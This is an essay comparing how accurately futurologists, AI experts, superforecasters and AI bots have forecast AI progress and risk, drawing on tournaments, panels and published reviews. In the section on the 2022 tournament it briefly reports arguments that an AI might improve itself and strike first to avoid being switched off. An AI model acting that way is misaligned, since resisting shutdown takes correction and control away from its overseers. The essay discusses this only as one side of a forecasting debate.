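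Karnofsky calls the overall record "fine". Asimov impressed him most. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 people would study documents and read passages from books on the screens of their phones, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Many of Clarke's correct predictions amounted to saying that progress would be unexciting. Heinlein did badly. Karnofsky at first admired Heinlein's prediction that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, but then found that Heinlein had said elsewhere that medicine would conquer it.

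Whether "fine" is a fair verdict depends on how hard the predictions were. Being right half the time is impressive if each prediction had a one-in-twenty chance of coming true, but it shows no skill if each had an even chance. Arb rated the predictions' difficulty to account for this, but the raters worked decades later and knew what had happened. Asimov's success rate on technology also falls from 73% to 48% if his eight ambiguous predictions count as misses.

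Karnofsky thinks today's forecasts about AI deserve more trust than these. The three writers mostly guessed, whereas his colleagues spent thousands of hours on their reports, weighed counterarguments and trained themselves in calibration. Even if the AI forecasts are no better than Asimov's, he argues, a 50% chance of being right about something so important is reason enough to take them seriously. That is a good argument for paying attention, but it doesn't show that a forecast of AI catastrophe has a 50% chance of being right, because accuracy about telephones and rockets is weak evidence of accuracy about unprecedented disasters. Heinlein did predict that humanity would not die out, but if he had been wrong, nobody would be left to record the error.

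Professional futurists have done about as well as the novelists. A 2002 paper checked *The Year 2000* by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, one of the most respected books in the field, and judged about 45% of its forecasts accurate. Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague of Karnofsky's, interpreted Kahn and Wiener as being 90% to 95% sure of their forecasts, and therefore considered them grossly overconfident. Karnofsky replies that overconfident people can still have something worth hearing. He is right if the listener knows about the overconfidence and adjusts for it. Someone who had planned around *The Year 2000* with 90% to 95% confidence in its forecasts would have been wrong at least five times as often as they expected.

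### Marking Kurzweil

Kurzweil is a better test, because in 1999 he published long lists of predictions for particular years. Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, organised a check of those for 2009, *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), which found about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. The results were much worse in a 2020 follow-up, in which 34 volunteers marked 105 statements about 2019. Karnofsky reports that 52% were marked outright "false", and that false or weakly false statements outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. The volunteers gave their best marks to the prediction that there would still be a human underclass. Many of the predictions that failed were about virtual reality, which Kurzweil had expected to be fully convincing to the touch.

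Kurzweil puts his own accuracy at 86%. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, explained the figure by saying that 115 of 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Diamandis cited a list on Wikipedia. Luu rescored the version of that list from when Diamandis wrote and got 7%. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* also assessed the predictions, which proved hard to score. It notes that the university, which charged executives $15,000 for nine days, depended on the credibility of Kurzweil's vision.

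Honest people can mark the same predictions very differently, partly because the wording is open to interpretation. Kurzweil claimed that by 2019 computers would be embedded everywhere, in walls, tables, chairs, desks, clothing, jewellery and bodies. A lenient marker calls this true because smart watches and pacemakers exist, while a strict one calls it false because ordinary chairs don't contain computers. Commenters on *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that "X is Y" can mean that X is always Y, usually Y or Y at least once. They also noted that Kurzweil and Armstrong had divided the text into predictions at different places.

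A predictor's score depends heavily on whether the marker divides each prediction into parts. Suppose every prediction has five parts, each with an independent 80% chance of coming true. Marking the parts separately gives a score of about 80%, while failing the whole prediction for one wrong part gives about 33% (0.8⁵). One reader who rechecked some of Kurzweil's predictions scored him at 10% to 20% instead of more than 50%, mainly by requiring every part to be basically right.

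A shared marking scheme narrows these differences but doesn't remove them. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* (January 2025), Spicer had a language model find the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles and mark them on Arb's scale. The model gave the same mark as Arb to seven of the ten predictions that both had found, and it generally marked more harshly. Spicer thinks a Brier score would be inappropriate for such material. Calculating one requires probabilities, and Asimov gave none.

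A government preparing for one detailed AI risk scenario should use the strict mark, because it needs every important part of the scenario to be right. The lenient mark is enough for someone who only wants to know whether computers will matter much more in thirty years, and Kurzweil did well on that question.

Luu criticizes the method as well as the marks. The method was to find an exponential trend and assume it would continue or speed up. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that human lifespans were growing by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years they would grow by more than a year every year, so people's remaining years would never run out. But life expectancy was rising by about 0.3 years a year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and the growth was slowing. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date from 2011 to 2029.

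The other futurists on Luu's list also did badly. Patrick Dixon, who writes about business trends, scored highest, at 10%. Kaku's 3% is more surprising, because he had tried to base his predictions on researchers' views, as many people recommend for AI. He interviewed more than 150 scientists for a 1997 book and claimed to report their emerging consensus, unlike futurists who only consumed technology. The interviews did not make his predictions accurate, though Luu graded only part of the book and Kaku may have misjudged what the scientists told him.

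Luu found better forecasts among people who worked on the technology they were predicting. Steve Yegge, a programmer, made nine predictions about computing in 2004 and got about half right. In internal memos from the 1990s, Microsoft employees correctly predicted that the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system. Luu thinks these people succeeded because they understood their subject in detail and studied their own mistakes, much as Tetlock found with good political forecasters.

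This is encouraging for AI researchers, but the comparison favors the insiders. Luu took the futurists from a ready-made list and the insiders from memory, and people remember the insiders who were right. Yegge was mostly looking five to ten years ahead, while some of the futurists were looking much further. Steve Ballmer of Microsoft also had excellent information, but he said there was no chance that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

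The economist Bryan Caplan has the best score in Luu's review, and reports winning all 23 of his settled bets. He waits for someone to make an extreme claim and then bets against it. This is a good way to expose bad predictions, but Luu notes that nobody can use it to predict a major change until that change is nearly certain.

### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the middle of any range. Gaps of fifty years were common, even between experts' predictions. But 34 of the 95 predictions put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years after they were made.

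This fits an old joke that AI is always twenty years away, which is close enough to make the work sound important and far enough off that the predictor may have retired before the prediction can be checked. Armstrong and Sotala also tested and rejected a rival theory, that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives because they hope it will save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

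Giving the same answer every year can be reasonable. Someone who has no idea how close AI is, and gives it a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, should say every year that it has an even chance of arriving within twenty years. But that answer reflects no knowledge of progress, which experts should be able to supply. People still joke that AI is always twenty years away. In October 2026, the economist John Quiggin republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book on the singularity. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) remarks that Kurzweil had anticipated nearly all of today's claims, and compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which is also always said to be twenty years away.

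Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, but this conclusion came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the database had no column for whether a person was an expert. The column Armstrong and Sotala used seems to record whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model or an argument. Brooks, Kurzweil and three other people therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

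Sorting the same database by people's actual work gives a different result. The dates below are for predictions made since 2000 and come from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*. The percentages come from Armstrong's recount after Grace found the error.

| Group | Median date for human-level AI | Predicted it 10–25 years ahead | Predicted it more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
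| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Researchers working on AGI | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* observes that the median predictions span seventy years. Futurists' predictions resembled those of researchers trying to build general intelligence, while most AI researchers predicted later dates than either group. Asking futurists instead of AI researchers would therefore have brought the expected date forward by twenty years. AI Impacts points out that this could happen even if no group knew more than the others, if people who expect AI soon choose to work on AGI. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages don't mean much.

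AI researchers have also made bold predictions that turned out wrong. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who had helped to write some of the first AI programs, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985 they could do very little of it. Few people knew more about AI than Simon, yet he chose the same twenty years that amateurs did. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched the field, and Kurzweil's 1999 book among its five case studies.

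A distinction in Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper helps explain such mistakes. They argue that people are fairly good at predicting "grind", a large amount of work of a known kind. Video game developers, for example, miss their release dates, but seldom by a huge margin. Insights are much harder to predict because nobody knows what is missing until someone finds it. AI developers can estimate how long the known work will take, but Simon's date could only have been right if known work was all that remained.

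### The economist who had been an AI researcher

Robin Hanson made Simon's mistake on a smaller scale and then spent decades trying not to repeat it. In 1983, as a 25-year-old physics student, he read about impressive new AI programs, decided that machines must be close to outthinking people, and left for Silicon Valley. He did AI research for nine years and later became an economist at George Mason University. He also wrote a book about a future economy run by copies of human brains, so he counts as both a futurist and a former AI researcher.

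In September 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI* (Bergal, 2019) contrasts this with the fifty years that AI researchers tended to give. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argues that innovation usually consists of many small improvements and a few larger ones. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives, for instance, rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. Hanson expected AI to advance in the same way. He thought that programs such as AlphaGo, which had beaten the best human players at Go, were no more remarkable for their time than the showpieces of earlier AI booms.

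Hanson used AI researchers' testimony selectively. He didn't believe their forecasts of forty or fifty years, because they gave much later dates when asked about jobs, an inconsistency that appears repeatedly in Grace's surveys. But he trusted them on how far the field had come. In 2012 he asked researchers how much progress they thought they had made, then calculated how long the rest would take at the same rate. In 2019 he still said that people with long experience of many AI problems were the best source on how much remained, and that they agreed it was a lot.

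That was a sensible way to use experts, because they described work they had seen and somebody else did the extrapolation. The weak point was the assumption that the rate would stay the same.

Hanson's later answer, in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, is hardly different. He gives a median date of about 2150, says he is "pretty sure" it won't happen in the next thirty years, and offers to bet on it. He gave this answer when the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were making news, so he may have changed his mind since. His main evidence was that the world pays human workers far more than it pays for machines, and pays very little for AI. He would start to worry when AI's share of that spending became high.

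AI progress up to late 2026 is evidence against this forecast. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) checked eighteen months of predictions and found that most groups had expected slower progress than occurred. The evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, unless people deliberately slowed it down. That is more than a century earlier than Hanson's forecast.

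A doubled pace would not by itself refute Hanson. If 124 years of work remained at the old pace, doubling it would still leave 62 years, and he would win a thirty-year bet. He would lose if the pace kept rising, or if much less work remained than he thought. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes the related point that METR's measurement of how much AI speeds up AI research doesn't show how quickly the resulting systems would master everything else, since data from other fields might be slow to collect. This is a good reason to doubt 2027 but a much weaker reason to expect 2150, because Hanson's date depends on steady progress, and progress has not been steady.

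Hanson's payments test may also show change too late. If a translator charges $50 for a job and a program does it for a cent, the program has replaced the translator while adding almost nothing to AI's share of the world's pay.

### Which futurologists?

Kurzweil has long predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires conversing well enough to be mistaken for a person. A committee that wanted a futurologist's view of AI could hear 2029 from him or 2150 from Hanson. Kurzweil has a much worse reputation for accuracy than Hanson, but his date for AI now looks closer to the truth. He deserves some credit for this, but less than it seems, because he expects nearly everything to accelerate and so would be right about any technology that did.

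The committee has no standard for choosing which futurologists to invite, because futurology has no examination, licence or agreed body of work. AI researchers publish papers that other researchers check, and superforecasters qualify by their scores. The Wikipedia list of futurologists that Luu used included Stephen Hawking, the musician Laurie Anderson, whose only predictions Luu could find were song lyrics, and a man who had no Wikipedia page of his own. Asimov, whom Karnofsky treated as a futurist, rejected the title of prophet. According to Big Issue, he liked to recall a story of his that predicted nobody would ever climb Everest and came out seven months after Hillary and Tenzing had done so.

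A committee would do better to assess candidates individually than to choose a profession. It could ask each candidate for old, dated predictions, including the failures, and for the reasoning behind the new ones. It should also ask how well the candidate knows AI, since knowledge of the subject separated Luu's better predictors from the rest. Several of those who passed would probably be AI researchers or, like Hanson, former ones. The committee would then have to decide whether to count them as futurologists or as AI experts, the group that futurologists were supposed to replace.

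## Who has forecast AI progress better, AI experts or superforecasters?

Unlike most futurologists, superforecasters have a record that other people have checked. Most of them earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting contest run by a research agency of the US intelligence services. Skill at predicting wars and elections may not carry over to AI, so since 2022 researchers in several studies have asked superforecasters and AI experts the same questions about AI. The experts have been somewhat better at predicting what AI would be able to do, but both groups have usually underestimated it.

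### Four months of argument

The largest comparison was the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to the end of October 2022. In it, 169 people estimated the danger from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, and forecast dozens of nearer-term events. The institute counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the reverse, but the same article reports answers from 88 superforecasters, so the institute's count must be right. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

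The tournament had four stages, in which participants revised their forecasts and written reasons as they discussed them in teams. The institute paid people for arguments that persuaded others. Nobody can wait until 2100 to reward a good forecaster, so for questions about years after 2030 it also rewarded people for correctly guessing what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The groups' median estimates for AI were:

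| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Some of that gap may come from how the two groups treat unprecedented disasters generally. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that nuclear experts put extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. People who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others.

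As Hadshar reports, the less worried participants mostly argued that killing everyone would be very hard, because millions of people live in remote places, an AI would have little reason to spend resources hunting them down, and people would defend themselves. The more worried replied that an AI might improve itself until it could kill in ways nobody had thought of, that it might strike first to avoid being switched off, and that it would need to succeed only once. Both groups still gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on preventing such disasters. A superforecaster who thinks extinction very unlikely can therefore agree with an AI safety researcher that AI safety needs more money.

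Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite the payments. The institute asked a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most kept their original answers.

Participants blamed the format for some of this. One described a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, in which comments took more than a week to arrive. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. In an account that Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes at length, McCluskey reported meeting only some of the experts, but noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and felt as well informed about AI risk as any of them. The organisers had apparently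 looked for people with respectable publications on catastrophic risks, which don't require experience in training models. The 3% is therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers in general would have said after four months of debate.

Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation, which is that people may look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were. This fits the explanation, but it also fits a consistent belief that AI will be harmless until it passes some threshold. Someone who believes that should make ordinary forecasts about next year's systems and frightening ones about 2100.

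The people who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. People who predict opinions well may also predict long-run events well, as they do over short periods. But the superforecasters' advantage in predicting answers came entirely from predicting one another's. They are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years, so they may have known what their friends thought.

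### What had happened by 2025

By September 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, which allowed the first real test of the forecasts. Overall, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

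The AI questions were less even. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
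| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On average, the experts gave these four results about two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did, although they still put each below 50%. The results weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models raised scores on all four tests, so the superforecasters made something closer to one mistake than four. If the results had been independent, multiplying each group's four probabilities together would give the chance of all four happening. The experts' product is about 65 times the superforecasters', which would then be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

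The pattern was similar on other questions. According to Astral Codex Ten, the superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, but a leak put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million. The superforecasters expected a machine to pass a strict version of the Turing test in 2060, while the experts expected it in 2045.

The experts' better result on AI may owe something to a general optimism about technology as well as to knowledge. In both AI and climate technology, experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide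 from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Individual AI experts and superforecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. These rules did well because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the difference between the two groups, but the median still did not beat the rule that extended current trends.

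### A panel that events keep overtaking

The institute's monthly panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025 and is arguably more representative than the tournament of the people a government might consult. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists and technical staff at leading AI companies. The experts comprise 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Only 20 of them worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia when the panel began. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

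In the first three rounds, the experts expected slightly more progress than the superforecasters, and both expected more than the public. The experts' professions made almost no difference to their forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between groups of experts, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists were not notably sceptical about AI, and people in industry were not notably excited. Disagreement between individual experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. Choosing different individuals from this panel as advisers would therefore change the answer more than choosing a different profession.

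One of the panel's long-range questions already has an answer. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 as the most important in mathematics, and six were still unsolved in 2025. The median forecast was 60%. A quarter of the experts said 81% or more, and a quarter said 30% or less. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six.

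An expert who said 81% gets a Brier score of 0.04 on this question, while one who said 30% gets 0.49. But even the optimists probably didn't expect a proof within fifteen months. If they thought the chance was the same each year until a proof was found, 81% over fifteen years means only about 10% a year, and the median of 60% means about 6%. Forecasts had hardly changed by the following summer, when the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem in 2026, as Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

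The panel also underestimated progress on smaller things. In November and December 2025, its median expert expected the best score on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The forecast was clearly too slow, but by a few problems on a very short test. A reader noted that this part had only 15 problems. Four earlier models had each solved one, three different ones in all, so GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 forecast by solving five.

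In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time it would take a skilled person. METR's highest measurement was then an hour and a half. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, with nearly eight months left for the highest measurement to rise further.

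By then the superforecasters no longer expected less AI progress than the experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. The panel also rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Over nine months, superforecasters raised their ratings about twice as much as experts did, though they started lower. These revisions count in their favour, since good forecasters should change their minds when they turn out to be wrong. They also make the 2022 tournament an unreliable guide to what superforecasters think now.

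Both groups still expected AGI to be a long way off. The panel defined it as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in their jobs, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, the experts expected it in 2050 and the superforecasters in 2047. Together, these answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that prediction markets forecast AGI in the 2030s, though their definitions differ.

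Scoring the panel requires knowing exactly what it forecast, and the institute misreported this in at least one case. It said that experts gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. Critics on an online forum noticed that the experts had instead estimated what percentage of the panel would choose the word "rapid" in 2030. Someone who expects 23% of the panel to choose it may be almost certain that progress will not be rapid, just as a pollster who expects a party to win 23% of the vote doesn't give it a 23% chance of winning the election. The institute corrected the wording.

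### People who expected a lot

Forecasters who expected rapid AI progress did better on some questions, as we would expect if most forecasters underestimated its pace. The research group Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 that 421 people made for AI Digest, a newsletter and website. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to something as bad as human extinction.

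| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
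| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

They forecast test scores well, apart from Cybench, but did worse on what happened outside the laboratory. They expected about half the revenue that the companies reached. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but even if the bolder forecasters had started from the correct one, the tripling they expected would have produced only about $19 billion. They also overestimated public concern about technology threefold. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of how much its models could help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it.

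AI researchers had a mixed record before that. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed 32 milestones from Grace's first survey, which 352 researchers had answered in 2016, and judged their forecasts "just right" overall. But a review co-drafted by the journalist Kelsey Piper found that researchers, superforecasters and nearly everyone else were surprised by how fast language models improved in 2022 and 2023. These findings can both be true, because a researcher whose forecasts were too early for robots that fold laundry and too late for chatbots that write essays would be about right on average.

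In Grace's 2023 survey, researchers gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to download and fine-tune a language model without help by 2028. They were probably right, and if anything too cautious. One RE-Bench task is to fine-tune GPT-2, an early language model, and by the end of 2025 the best system scored above the human experts' level on the five tasks it attempted.

Some forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described AI taking over programming and then becoming superintelligent within a single year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had described. Later data raised this to about 75%. In Todd's review of eighteen months of forecasts, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts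 underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks a reader would have done well to assume that whatever those leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third among Epoch's 421 forecasters, still underestimated AI progress the following year. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that by December AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best model at that point managed tasks of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and the forecast already looked much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very rough, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours, because the test contained few tasks that long.

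All these results depend on tests that may overstate AI's abilities. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on such tests with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Test-based estimates of the length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time were 33 times the length found in OpenAI's own work, and 41 times that found at Google. If Naam is right, superforecasters had good reason to doubt that high test scores would translate into useful work, even though they got the scores wrong. The revenue figures suggest the opposite, since customers' spending on AI grew much faster than even enthusiasts expected.

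### Machines that forecast

AI systems have themselves become good forecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has run contests between a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the bots lost. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots were well behind in the second quarter of 2025, with a score of −20.03, but scored −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026, which is a statistical tie. Individual people still held the top four places that summer.

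Bots did better still in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. A bot called laertes was leading on 20 August 2026, and AI systems took the top two places when the contest ended in September. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, a judgement he withdraws in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He has been working with an AI forecasting company, but the contest results don't depend on his opinion.

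In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also announced that several AI models had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its own test, ForecastBench. Good Judgment, the company that certifies superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, so the newest models were being compared with an old result. The company has a commercial interest in superforecasters, but the objection is fair. The Metaculus contests avoid the problem because people and bots answer the same questions at the same time.

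Alexander gives two reasons why AI models can't yet settle the disagreement about AI risk. The first is that policy usually depends on conditional forecasts, such as how likely an AI catastrophe would be if governments required safety tests. When the institute tried conditional questions about a year earlier, the models did much worse than on ordinary ones, and experts Alexander spoke to thought the models were still behind the best people. Researchers at the institute are using the strategy game *Freeciv* to test whether models can predict the effects of a decision. Unlike real history, the same game can be replayed with one thing changed.

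Second, AI forecasters underestimate AI progress, just as human ones do. The 5% chance of a Millennium Problem being solved in 2026 came from the best human and AI forecasters. So language models' success at forecasting elections gives little reason to prefer their 10% estimate of existential risk from AI to a human estimate.

### From capabilities to catastrophe

The experts' better record on AI capabilities might seem to favour their higher estimates of risk. It does so only in part, because a capable system would also have to cause a disaster. If *A* is the arrival of a sufficiently capable system and *C* is the catastrophe,

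$$P(C)=P(A)\times P(C\mid A)$$

where the last term is the chance of catastrophe once the system exists. Results on tests and mathematical problems are evidence about the first term. They say much less about the second, and that is where superforecasters and experts disagree most.

After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%. The AI experts who answered an equivalent pair of questions raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The assumption more than quadrupled the superforecasters' estimate, but it was still only a sixth of the experts'.

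METR found the same pattern in a pilot study with the institute, published in August 2025. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When they assumed that AI had outdone human researchers on month-long projects, the two groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%. But the experts gave each of four extreme events, including a doubling of the world's energy use within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID, more than an 18% chance, while the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. Assuming that AI progress had become three or even ten times as fast did not close that gap.

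These percentages come from only 18 participants, chosen partly for their interest in forecasting AI, so they could easily have been different with another group. But the participants' reasons help to explain the disagreement. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform the world. Superforecasters were divided about that, and many expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent the extreme effects. Tests of programming or mathematics can't show who is right about those obstacles and interventions.

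Capabilities still matter to anyone who thinks that more capable AI is more dangerous. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert on its panel gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress was slow up to 2030, and 10% if it was rapid. Someone who accepts those figures and thinks slow and rapid progress equally likely should give 6%, then raise that to 10% on learning that progress is rapid. Forecasters who underestimated AI progress should therefore usually raise their risk estimates, by an amount that depends on what they already believed about the danger.

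Even assuming rapid progress, this panel's 10% is below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 without that assumption. The difference between two groups called experts is a reason to doubt that either represents the field.

The most accurate forecasters have not been consistently more or less worried either. The institute compared the tournament participants' scores on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. This is not a strong test, because many of those questions had nothing to do with AI, but it undermines the claim that better forecasters are less worried. One reader of the institute's announcement noted that Samotsvety, a group with an outstanding forecasting record, gives a higher chance of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. In Epoch's review, people who expected high-level machine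 intelligence by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than people who expected it later.

In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk to look for events before 2030 that would most change their minds. The worried group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Some of the original tournament's questions will also resolve in 2030. The tournament's experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, and its superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the superforecasters will have made another large mistake about capabilities, but their view that AGI is unlikely to kill everyone could still be correct.

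Forecasts of smaller disasters would be a better test of who understands the danger. The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. Here the superforecasters gave the higher estimate, 70% against the experts' 62%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happened, had a 50% chance of happening by 2035.

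## How do selection, incentives and private information affect each group?

In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI about eight times higher than the superforecasters did. The experts may have understood the danger better, but the gap could also come from how people enter each group, what they gain by sounding worried or calm, or information that only some of them have.

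### Careers that sort people by opinion

In an online forum discussion of the tournament, one member argued that people who overestimate the risk from AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers. Another agreed that this was plausible but said selection could also affect the forecasters. Those who came to think the danger was serious might already have left to work on AI safety, leaving the unworried ones to represent general forecasting.

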